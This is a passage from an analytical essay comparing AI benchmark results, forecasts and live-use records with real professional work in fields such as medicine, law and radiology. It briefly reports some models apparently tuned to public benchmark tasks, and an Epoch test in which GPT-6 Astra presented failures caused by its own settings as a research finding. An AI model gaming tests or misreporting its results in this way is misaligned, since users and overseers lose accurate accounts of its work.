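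Todd and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, though ordinary forecasters expected the technology to advance more slowly than it has. Leaders of AI companies were only a little too early about the technology but clearly too early about jobs. One explanation is that they reasoned directly from what their systems could do to what employers would do, while others assumed that firms change slowly.

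Some of AI's economic effects arrived sooner than forecast. Revenue grew much faster than in nearly all predictions, including those in *AI 2027* and those made by enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey. The share of work tasks done with AI's help was also above the forecast. Firms and individuals bought and used AI sooner than expected, but few people lost their jobs as a result. The economic forecasts that predicted change too soon were mainly those that required employers to cut staff.

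### Whether the record carries over to professions

Forecasts about law or accountancy almost never resolve, so hardly any have been scored. Researchers ask about benchmarks because, unlike professional work, they give a clear answer by a fixed date. Epoch AI points out that even RE-Bench, which is meant to measure AI's ability to do AI research, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback. Real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks running side by side, so an expert-level score on RE-Bench doesn't mean that AI can do a researcher's job.

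In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, more than 100 AI experts similarly warned of an "evaluation gap", because benchmark results alone don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice (Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026). Naam adds that this gap is growing. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. If Naam is right, a forecaster could predict every benchmark result correctly and still expect AI to take over research work too soon.

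The mathematical results are the best argument on the other side. Solving a famous open problem is the highest achievement in a profession, and people doubted AI could do it for the same reason they now doubt AI in other fields, which is that answering test questions is different from doing original work. They were wrong by decades. But answers in mathematics are unusually easy to check. A computer can verify the formal version of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis line by line, and thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. No program can verify a lawyer's advice to settle a case in that way.

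When a forecast says that AI will reach a certain score on a bar exam by 2028, the record since 2022 is a good reason to expect it earlier. The record gives much less reason to adjust a forecast about lawyers' work in either direction. The closest thing to a test of such forecasts is LEAP's question about the share of work tasks done with AI's help. The share was 5.7%, higher than the forecast of about 4%, but it includes tasks where the help was minor, such as an accountant asking a chatbot to reword an email.

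## How close AI is to professional work

Tests of AI differ in how closely they resemble professional work, so a forecaster can be right about every test score and still be wrong about a profession. Examinations resemble the work least, followed by written work that experts grade, and then complete projects for paying clients. Records of people using AI in their own jobs are the closest to practice. AI mostly does worse on tests that are closer to real work, and the size of the drop depends on what the easier test left out.

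### Examinations and a trial of medical advice

AI has saturated many examinations, including GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis removed it from its combined index soon after GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. In the same weeks, the firm raised the share of hidden tests from 20% to 45% so that models can't do well by memorising the questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, both with access to tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder examination with expert-level questions in many subjects, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*.

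An examination supplies the relevant facts and the question, so it doesn't test whether a candidate can find them. This matters less for human candidates, because a person who has learned enough medicine to pass has usually also learned to talk to patients. There is no reason to assume the same of a machine.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten, one of which described a young man with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, on a scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever source they would normally use.

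| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a language model did no better than the control group. The conversations show that the models' knowledge didn't help because users often left out details the model needed and didn't always recognise the right condition when a model mentioned it. Drawing out details and making sure the patient has understood are a large part of a doctor's work in a consultation. Tests with simulated patients, which developers often use because they are cheap, did not reveal the problem.

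All three models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the systems of December 2026, whose questions to users may well be better. The participants were also acting out an illness they didn't have, and no group consulted a doctor, so the trial doesn't measure how close AI is to a physician. But it does show that a model can score almost perfectly on a written case and still give advice that doesn't help the people using it. To show that they have closed that gap, newer models would have to do well in the same kind of trial, not on a harder exam.

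### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI on tasks that take longer than an examination question. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.
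2. An AI agent tries each task six times, mostly with a computer program marking the result.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task.
4. It reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

One can write the curve in terms of odds. If h is the 50% horizon, t is the human time for a task and b is the steepness of the curve, then

odds of success = (h/t)ᵇ

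Take an invented system with h = 8 hours and b = 1:

| Human time for the task | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI succeeds | 99% | 89% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The same system has a horizon of eight hours at a 50% success rate, two hours at 80% and five minutes at 99%. News reports usually give the 50% figure, but few clients would accept that success rate from an accountant. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

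For Anthropic's Mythos, which METR added in May 2026, Naam gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours, while the Forecasting Research Institute's figure was 3 hours 6 minutes. METR warned alongside that result that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks had become too easy. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and none took more than 30 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did much worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of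 AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd has put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours, but that figure comes from extending the older trend with an index of other test scores.

Individual horizons are rough estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that the choice of tasks alone could often make a figure wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise the 80% ones by up to 100%. Both horizons come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon because the whole curve becomes flatter (METR, 2026).

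A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The speed of AI's improvement on these tasks is fairly well established, although its exact level is not. METR found that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including the attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of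 2.3.

These results may not apply to law or medicine. Most of METR's tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they include complete instructions. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, not someone who has worked on the project for years. METR found similar exponential growth in some other fields, but from different starting levels. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work, so the same system might manage a day's work in one field and only a minute's work in another.

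Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty outside software. A family doctor's appointment lasts ten minutes, but a good decision can depend on having known the patient for a decade. A lawyer can take just one sentence to advise a client to settle. A 40-hour time horizon doesn't show that an AI can make that decision or give that advice.

### GDPval and other graded work

Several benchmarks use office work instead of software. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, compare three of them:

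| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Mercor, a data company | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Work covered | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Design, video, audio and other work one can judge by eye or ear |
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Where they come from | Professionals wrote them | Professionals wrote them, and reviewers made them harder for AI | Freelancers had done them for paying clients |
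| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Marking | Experts compare the result with a professional's | An AI checks a list of facts | Experts compare the result with the freelancer's |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

In GDPval, an expert in the occupation compares a professional's work with an AI's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls it a tie. The tasks include preparing a price quotation for a medical equipment maker's customer and turning two field investigators' notes into a report on an insurance claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached the 74% by winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%.

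Newer models score higher on the tasks that OpenAI has made public, but their results on unpublished tasks are less impressive. Mercor extended the benchmark with tasks that developers had not seen:

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
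| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Mercor's tasks may be harder, which would lower every score, but that can't explain why Fable 5 came last of the five models on the public tasks and first on the new ones. The most likely reason is that developers had tuned some models to the public tasks, deliberately or not. A claim that AI matches professionals on 85% of their work therefore depends on which set of tasks the figure comes from.

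OpenAI tested its November 2026 models on GDPval v2, a new internal version of the test with longer projects. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Outsiders can't access the test, so the figure is mainly evidence that progress has continued.

The same launch included results from a stricter test of legal assignments, which gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented court case. GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. This scoring is closer to how a court or client would treat the work. In GDPval, a well-written report with one dangerous mistake could still win if the judge preferred it overall or missed the mistake.

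All these tests leave out the back-and-forth with a client. The AI gets one complete set of instructions and hands in one result. A client who asks for a quotation often doesn't know what to ask for, changes the order halfway through, or forgets to mention a deadline. APEX-Agents deliberately includes duplicate files and documents from unrelated projects, but Brand and Burnham note that even this test doesn't require the AI to know the firm's policies or strategy. They conclude that if AI scored high, professionals would move to delegating work and checking it, as programmers have, but the scores wouldn't show that AI could do the whole job.

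### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing a complete job because clients had already paid for every project in it, about $600 on average. One client wanted a 3D model and five animations for a pair of earbuds, which took a freelancer 60 hours. Another wanted an arrangement of *Singing in the Rain* for a particular set of instruments. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers.

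Three judges compare each AI result with the freelancer's work and decide by majority whether it fails, meets or exceeds the standard that a reasonable client would expect. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI result meets or exceeds that standard. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between judges, which is high for a judgment of quality.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, according to *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025). About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, roughly twice Opus 4.8's 8.3%. The increase from 2.5% to 16.1% corresponds to a rise from 6 to about 39 of 240 projects. Several newer models have come out since, so the best systems of December 2026 can probably do more.

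Smarter models explain only part of the rise. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says the newer models also had better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The original set-up gave agents one hour and lacked much of the necessary software. But better tools weren't enough on their own, since Opus 4.5 had them and still scored only 4%.

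AI's 16% success rate on this index of freelance projects is misleading without context. The rate rose more than sixfold in eight months, but the projects are mostly visual and no client asked for a second draft. The score is little guide to how AI would do a lawyer's work, since AI has long been weaker at pictures and sound than at text. It does show that AI still usually fails when a project has dozens of details and the client needs nearly all of them to be right.

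### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether AI could do the jobs of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders used the same list of requirements they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

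The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as a failure on every task, because if a colleague had submitted such work, someone would have had to reject or revise it. The third that the models miss also tends to be the hard part. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but crowded so much information into a chart that readers could hardly have used it.

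In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of an outside contractor. On the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a system meant to check its own work.

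The "no task at all" result is less absolute than it sounds. Before the October results, the researchers had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks leave the list once AI can do them, the list will always consist of tasks that AI fails. The test is also small, and the people who set and graded it do the work being tested, though their public record doesn't suggest that they want AI to look weak. The test's strength is that its standard already existed, because Epoch had to decide every week whether a piece of work was good enough to publish.

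### Records of live use

Some AI companies now publish how often their own researchers get what they want from AI. Naam uses these records to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on 9-minute tasks at Google and 16-minute tasks at OpenAI. Benchmark scores imply roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI. The 16-minute estimate already includes Naam's upward adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

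Live records include the complications that tests remove, but unlike results on a fixed test, they depend on which tasks people choose to give the AI. The success rate will look low if researchers hand over the tasks they are stuck on, and high if they hand over only routine work. As they come to trust the AI more, they may give it harder work, so the measured horizon could stay flat while the AI improves. The companies' figures also describe AI research, where users are experts in AI, and nobody has published comparable records for a law firm or hospital.

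Coworkers may see failures in work that the AI user counted as a success. In a 2025 survey of 1,150 US workers, which Jones also reports, 40% said that in the past month they had received poor AI-generated work that they or a colleague had to redo.

### How AI can prove theorems and still fail at office work

Epoch published its second round in the same month that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. It seems strange that AI can settle a question open since 1859 but can't be trusted with a research group's graphics.

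The Riemann hypothesis is fully stated, so nobody working on it has to guess what a client meant or follow an unwritten house style. Epoch's chart, by contrast, had to suit a particular audience, and the designers could recognise a bad chart more easily than they could write a rule against it. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

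Checking makes an even bigger difference. Suppose that an AI has a 1% chance of proving a theorem in one attempt, and that the attempts are independent. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

If an AI attempts a proof 500 times and succeeds about five times, a proof checker can discard the failures with little effort, and people see only a proof that works. If the same AI gave a client 500 pieces of legal advice, of which about five were excellent, nobody would know which five without a checker. Because one correct attempt is enough in mathematics, an AI can succeed there with a success rate far too low for professional work, which has to be right nearly every time, on the first try.

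AI is also easier to train on work that is easy to check, because developers can reward correct answers automatically. This explains why AI improved fastest in mathematics and programming, and suggests that parts of other professions will follow if someone finds a way to check them. For example, a program can check the arithmetic in a tax return, but not whether the client mentioned every source of income.

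The proofs are still genuine, and AI's abilities, though uneven, are uneven at a higher level than before. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with a few lighted keys into a games console. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* reports that the model worked out how to control the device without public instructions and wrote six games on the first try. Mollick calls the present state "Jagged AGI" because AI matches experts at much of what people do on a computer but falls well behind in parts of many tasks. He adds that the gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. They will presumably also be harder for a busy professional to notice.

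### Forecasters against AI

Forecasting allows quite a fair comparison between AI and experts, because events show who was right. The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular tournaments between AI systems, or "bots", and professionals chosen for their record. In the round from January to April 2026, a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how high the US petrol price would be in April. Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on other questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers.

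If the event happens, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Zero means a draw, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Metaculus reports these averages:

| Round | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
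| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave a 50% chance to something that happened and the professionals gave it 61%. They would score −1.25 if the professionals gave it just under 51%. A lead that small could easily be luck. The gap grew until mid-2025, so anyone extending the trend then would have expected the bots to fall further behind.

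The professionals had a clearer lead when Metaculus ranked everyone individually, with nine of the ten beating every bot. Combining forecasts apparently helps the bots more than the professionals, perhaps because the bots' individual mistakes partly cancel out. The professionals also had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reviewed the evidence in July 2026 and found the best human forecasters and the best bots too close to separate, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, people took the first two places and a bot made by the company Preseen came third. Another company's bot estimated a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the US will halve by 2040. Preseen's bot estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster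 estimated 5–10%. The 7% estimate took five minutes and cost $8, while a client would once have paid thousands of dollars for a similar one, but nobody will know for years whether any of the three is right.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, and in early 2026 the superforecasters still led. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that even an AI victory there would prove less than it seems to. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes three main objections:

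- The human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024, whereas AI now answers different questions. A statistical adjustment for difficulty connects the two, and it adds uncertainty.
- Many questions are about weather, sport or share prices, where AI benefits from having the data. On questions from prediction markets, the error of the best AI was almost 50% larger than the superforecasters'.
- New AI systems take the test every two weeks, so one of them may eventually pass by luck.

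The last objection can be illustrated with a calculation. If twenty systems each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but the objections are sound, and some come from superforecasters who expect AI to pass as early as 2028. The objections don't apply in the same way to the Metaculus result, because both sides answered the same new questions in the same week.

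Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who doubt that superhuman AI is near, have predicted that AI will never do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think the remaining error is mostly chance, the part of the Brier score that no forecaster can reduce. Their prediction would be refuted if AI kept pulling ahead of the best people instead of stopping at about their level. The 2026 results are consistent with either outcome. Even if AI clearly outperformed people at forecasting events, that would cover only part of the job, since professional forecasters also help clients decide which questions to ask and revise their answers as news arrives.

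### Reliability over long tasks

A forecast is a single answer, but most professional work is a chain of steps, and errors compound along it as they do for a robot. If the errors are independent and nobody repairs them, an AI that gets 99% of steps right completes 69 in a row with a chance of

0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 50%

To have a 90% chance of finishing those 69 steps, the AI would need to get each one right about 99.85% of the time, or make roughly a seventh as many mistakes. This is one reason a system that looks nearly perfect in a short demonstration can have only an even chance of completing a week's work.

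The assumptions that mistakes are independent and never repaired both affect the result. If the AI notices and repairs half of its mistakes, the effective success rate per step rises to 99.5%, and the chance of finishing rises to 71%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is 93%. So an AI that learns to check its work can become far more reliable over long tasks without getting any better at the individual steps. That is probably part of why time horizons have grown so fast. It is also why Epoch's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work is bad news.

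Real errors aren't independent, either. According to METR, on tasks about as long as its time horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* describes the same pattern in the company's own tests of agents. Fable 5 succeeded reliably on 45% of the tasks where Opus 4.8 had mixed results, but on only 7% of those where Opus 4.8 had consistently failed. Toloka sells testing services, so it has a reason to stress hidden failures. If the pattern is general, asking the AI to try again helps only on tasks with mixed results. A professional who knows which tasks the AI consistently fails can at least keep those, which would be impossible if errors fell at random.

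An average score doesn't show how consistently a model answers the same question. On a test that requires finding and combining figures from real spreadsheets, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts, according to OpenAI. Its average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it failed each of them only once. In the second case, an accountant could catch most mistakes by running each question several times and comparing the answers, but in the first case, repeating a question would never correct a wrong answer.

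In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University propose a way to measure such differences directly. They borrow ideas from fields such as aviation, where engineers care about how a system fails as well as how often. Their twelve measures fall into four groups: whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes in the instructions or tools, how predictable its failures are, and how much damage they do. They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly, while accuracy had improved much more. Those models are older than the ones that wrote the proofs of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed. A law firm choosing an AI system today would still learn more from these twelve measures than from a one-point difference in average accuracy, but developers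 seldom publish them.

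## Why greater capability does not by itself replace a profession

Suppose developers solve the reliability problem, and AI does every task on a list of a radiologist's or lawyer's work better and more cheaply than people do. Many forecasts go straight from there to the end of the profession. That step needs four more premises, which forecasters seldom state:

- The listed tasks make up the whole job.
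- Demand is fixed, so if each piece of work takes half the time, half the people are enough.
- Clients and the law accept the machine's work with no professional behind it.
- Firms can reorganise around the machine quickly.

The effect on a profession depends on which premise is false. Slow reorganisation by firms only delays replacement, while growing demand may increase the number of people in the profession. Radiology is the best case to examine first, because a famous forecast about it relied on all four premises and was made ten years ago.

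### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that AI would soon end radiology as a profession (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). He said hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they do. Both deadlines have now passed.

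Image-reading AI is now in use. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* describes one health system that uses over 250 AI models, mostly in radiology and cardiology. People disagree about how willingly radiologists have adopted it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says they are doing so enthusiastically, while the radiologist Saurabh Jha has written about why his colleagues have been slow. AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* reports a survey finding that 66% of US physicians use AI daily or weekly, with radiologists among the heaviest users. But the survey also counts doctors who use AI to dictate notes, so it doesn't show how much of the image reading AI does.

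The number of radiologists kept rising. The table combines yearly counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Chart 2. Total number of radiologists mainly providing patient care, 2000–19* with results from a Yale study summarised in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*.

| United States | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists mainly treating patients, 2000–2010 | 28,444 | 34,230 | +20% |
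| The same, 2010–2019 | 34,230 | 37,068 | +8% |
| Practising radiologists, 2010–2022 | 34,328 | 38,306 | +12% |
| Practising radiologists per 100,000 people, 2010–2022 | 11.1 | 11.5 | +4% |
| Doctors training in radiology, 2010–2024 | 4,584 | 5,630 | +23% |
| Training positions offered in the year, 2010–2025 | 1,090 | 1,449 | +33% |

Other organisations count radiologists differently. KFF's *Professionally Active Specialist Physicians by Field* (2026) lists 48,445 diagnostic radiologists in September 2026, while Becker's *How 1 million active US physicians break down across 52 specialties* lists 28,618 for 2024. Comparing numbers from different lists could make the profession appear to boom or collapse. The number rises within each series that covers several years.

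Young doctors did not take Hinton's advice either. In 2025, 961 applicants for training in diagnostic radiology failed to get a place, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), and about half of searches for a radiologist in 2023 left the job unfilled. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. The American College of Radiology says the number of scans has grown faster than the number of radiologists, though it gives no total. It also reports that the share of radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. Some may have left because they were worried about AI, but the college suspects burnout, and the rate had nearly doubled before the pandemic.

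Hinton has corrected himself twice. In 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie, *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). In June 2026 he gave a fuller account and named two errors in an interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*.

Hinton misjudged the demand for scans when he forecast that AI would overtake radiologists. The radiologist's time is a good part of the cost of a scan, so when AI makes reading faster and cheaper, doctors order more scans. He also misjudged the job. He based his view of the whole profession on a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and had become a radiologist who only interpreted scans. Most radiologists also do other things, such as discussing treatment with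 people.

Geoffrey Hinton still expects AI to eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few difficult ones. When asked whether there would be more or fewer radiologists, he said he didn't know. This claim is much weaker than his 2016 one, and more sensible, because it predicts who will read scans without predicting what will happen to the profession.

### Whether demand explains it

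Hinton's account of demand sounds convincing, but the arithmetic is demanding. Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to price by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that reading makes up 40% of the price of a scan and that AI halves the reading time. If buyers get the whole saving, the new price as a share of the old one is

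1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

The price falls by 20%, but each scan needs only half as much of a radiologist's time. Total hours therefore stay level only if the number of scans doubles. With a constant elasticity e, the number of scans is multiplied by 1.25ᵉ, because 1/0.8 = 1.25. Setting this equal to 2 gives

e = ln 2 / ln 1.25 ≈ 3.1

| Elasticity | Scans, compared with before | Radiologist hours, compared with before |
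|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.05 times | 52% |
| 1 | 1.25 times | 63% |
| 2 | 1.56 times | 78% |
| 3.1 | 2 times | 100% |

An elasticity of 3.1 would be extraordinarily high for medicine. The usual figure for medical care is about 0.2, from a RAND experiment in the 1970s and early 1980s with families on different insurance plans. Insured patients pay little of the price, and most people don't want a scan just because it is cheap. A smaller time saving wouldn't make the explanation plausible, because as long as reading is 40% of the price, the elasticity has to be above 1/0.4 = 2.5 however little time AI saves.

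So something else must be keeping radiologists busy, and part of it is an aging population. Diagnostic Imaging cites an estimate that people aged 65 and over account for 30% of all imaging, and their number grows every year. The number of radiologists grew by 20% between 2000 and 2010, well before modern image-reading AI, so the rising demand can't be mainly an effect of AI. Where patients are already waiting, faster reading first shortens the queue. More scans then get read without any change in price, and elasticity hardly matters until the queue is gone.

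AI has probably not halved the time radiologists spend reading scans. Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI will reshape radiology without replacing radiologists* quotes the radiologist Curtis Langlotz, who points out that even an AI that beats skilled radiologists on average makes some mistakes that they wouldn't. If it reads 98 scans in 100 correctly and nothing indicates which two are wrong, somebody still has to check all 100. People are not naturally good at this kind of checking. Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* describes unconscious biases that lead doctors to trust an AI too much or to dismiss it when it is right.

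The profession's growth therefore doesn't show that radiologists would be safe from an AI that needed no checking. If the elasticity is near 0.2, such a system would sharply reduce the hours radiologists spend reading images once the backlog had cleared.

The calculation gives better prospects for lawyers. The lowest elasticity that keeps hours level is 1 divided by labour's share of the price, so if nearly all of a client's bill is for the lawyer's time, an elasticity slightly above 1 is enough. Prospects are worse where demand is limited. Farming shed most of its workers as machines improved, because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Hinton puts call centres in the same group and expects AI to replace everyone there. His interviewer disagreed, and said that companies which give the simple calls to AI now let their staff spend longer with each remaining customer.

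Bank tellers are the usual example of growing demand protecting a job. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, points out that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers. That demand protected tellers' jobs for decades, but customers stopped needing branches once they could bank on their phones, and the number of US tellers has fallen substantially since about 2010.

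### AI as a "normal technology"

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor mainly dispute the other two premises, that clients and the law accept the machine and that firms reorganise quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control and expect its economic effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

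"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a method, the building of products that use it, the decision to adopt a product, and diffusion, in which a technology spreads through firms and professions and the work changes around it. Each stage has its own speed limit. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity had still barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant training and managing workers differently.

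Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will have difficulty acquiring a firm's knowledge because much of it is not written down, and clients may not want an AI company to have the rest. Learning from mistakes is also slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learned through repeated practice, but this took over two decades because each round of driving on real roads had to be safe enough before it could begin.

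On this view, no announcement from a laboratory can mark the end of a profession. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and changed the world at once. They argue that AGI's arrival would be neither obvious nor immediately transformative. Narayanan told a conference of AI researchers in July 2026 that even an AI that builds its own successor would not put people out of work overnight. But he also said that today's models are already good enough to transform the economy, and would do so over a couple of decades even if they never improved. A lawyer who is 35 now would probably still be working at the end of that period.

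#### Law

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies the argument to American lawyers. The most direct barrier is the ban on practising law without a licence, and it is uncertain how far the ban covers AI tools. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, has faced lawsuits alleging unlicensed practice since at least 2011. In debt cases, more than 70% of defendants lose because they never respond, although responding is often simple. AI could help them respond, but an organisation that offered this help might be breaking the law.

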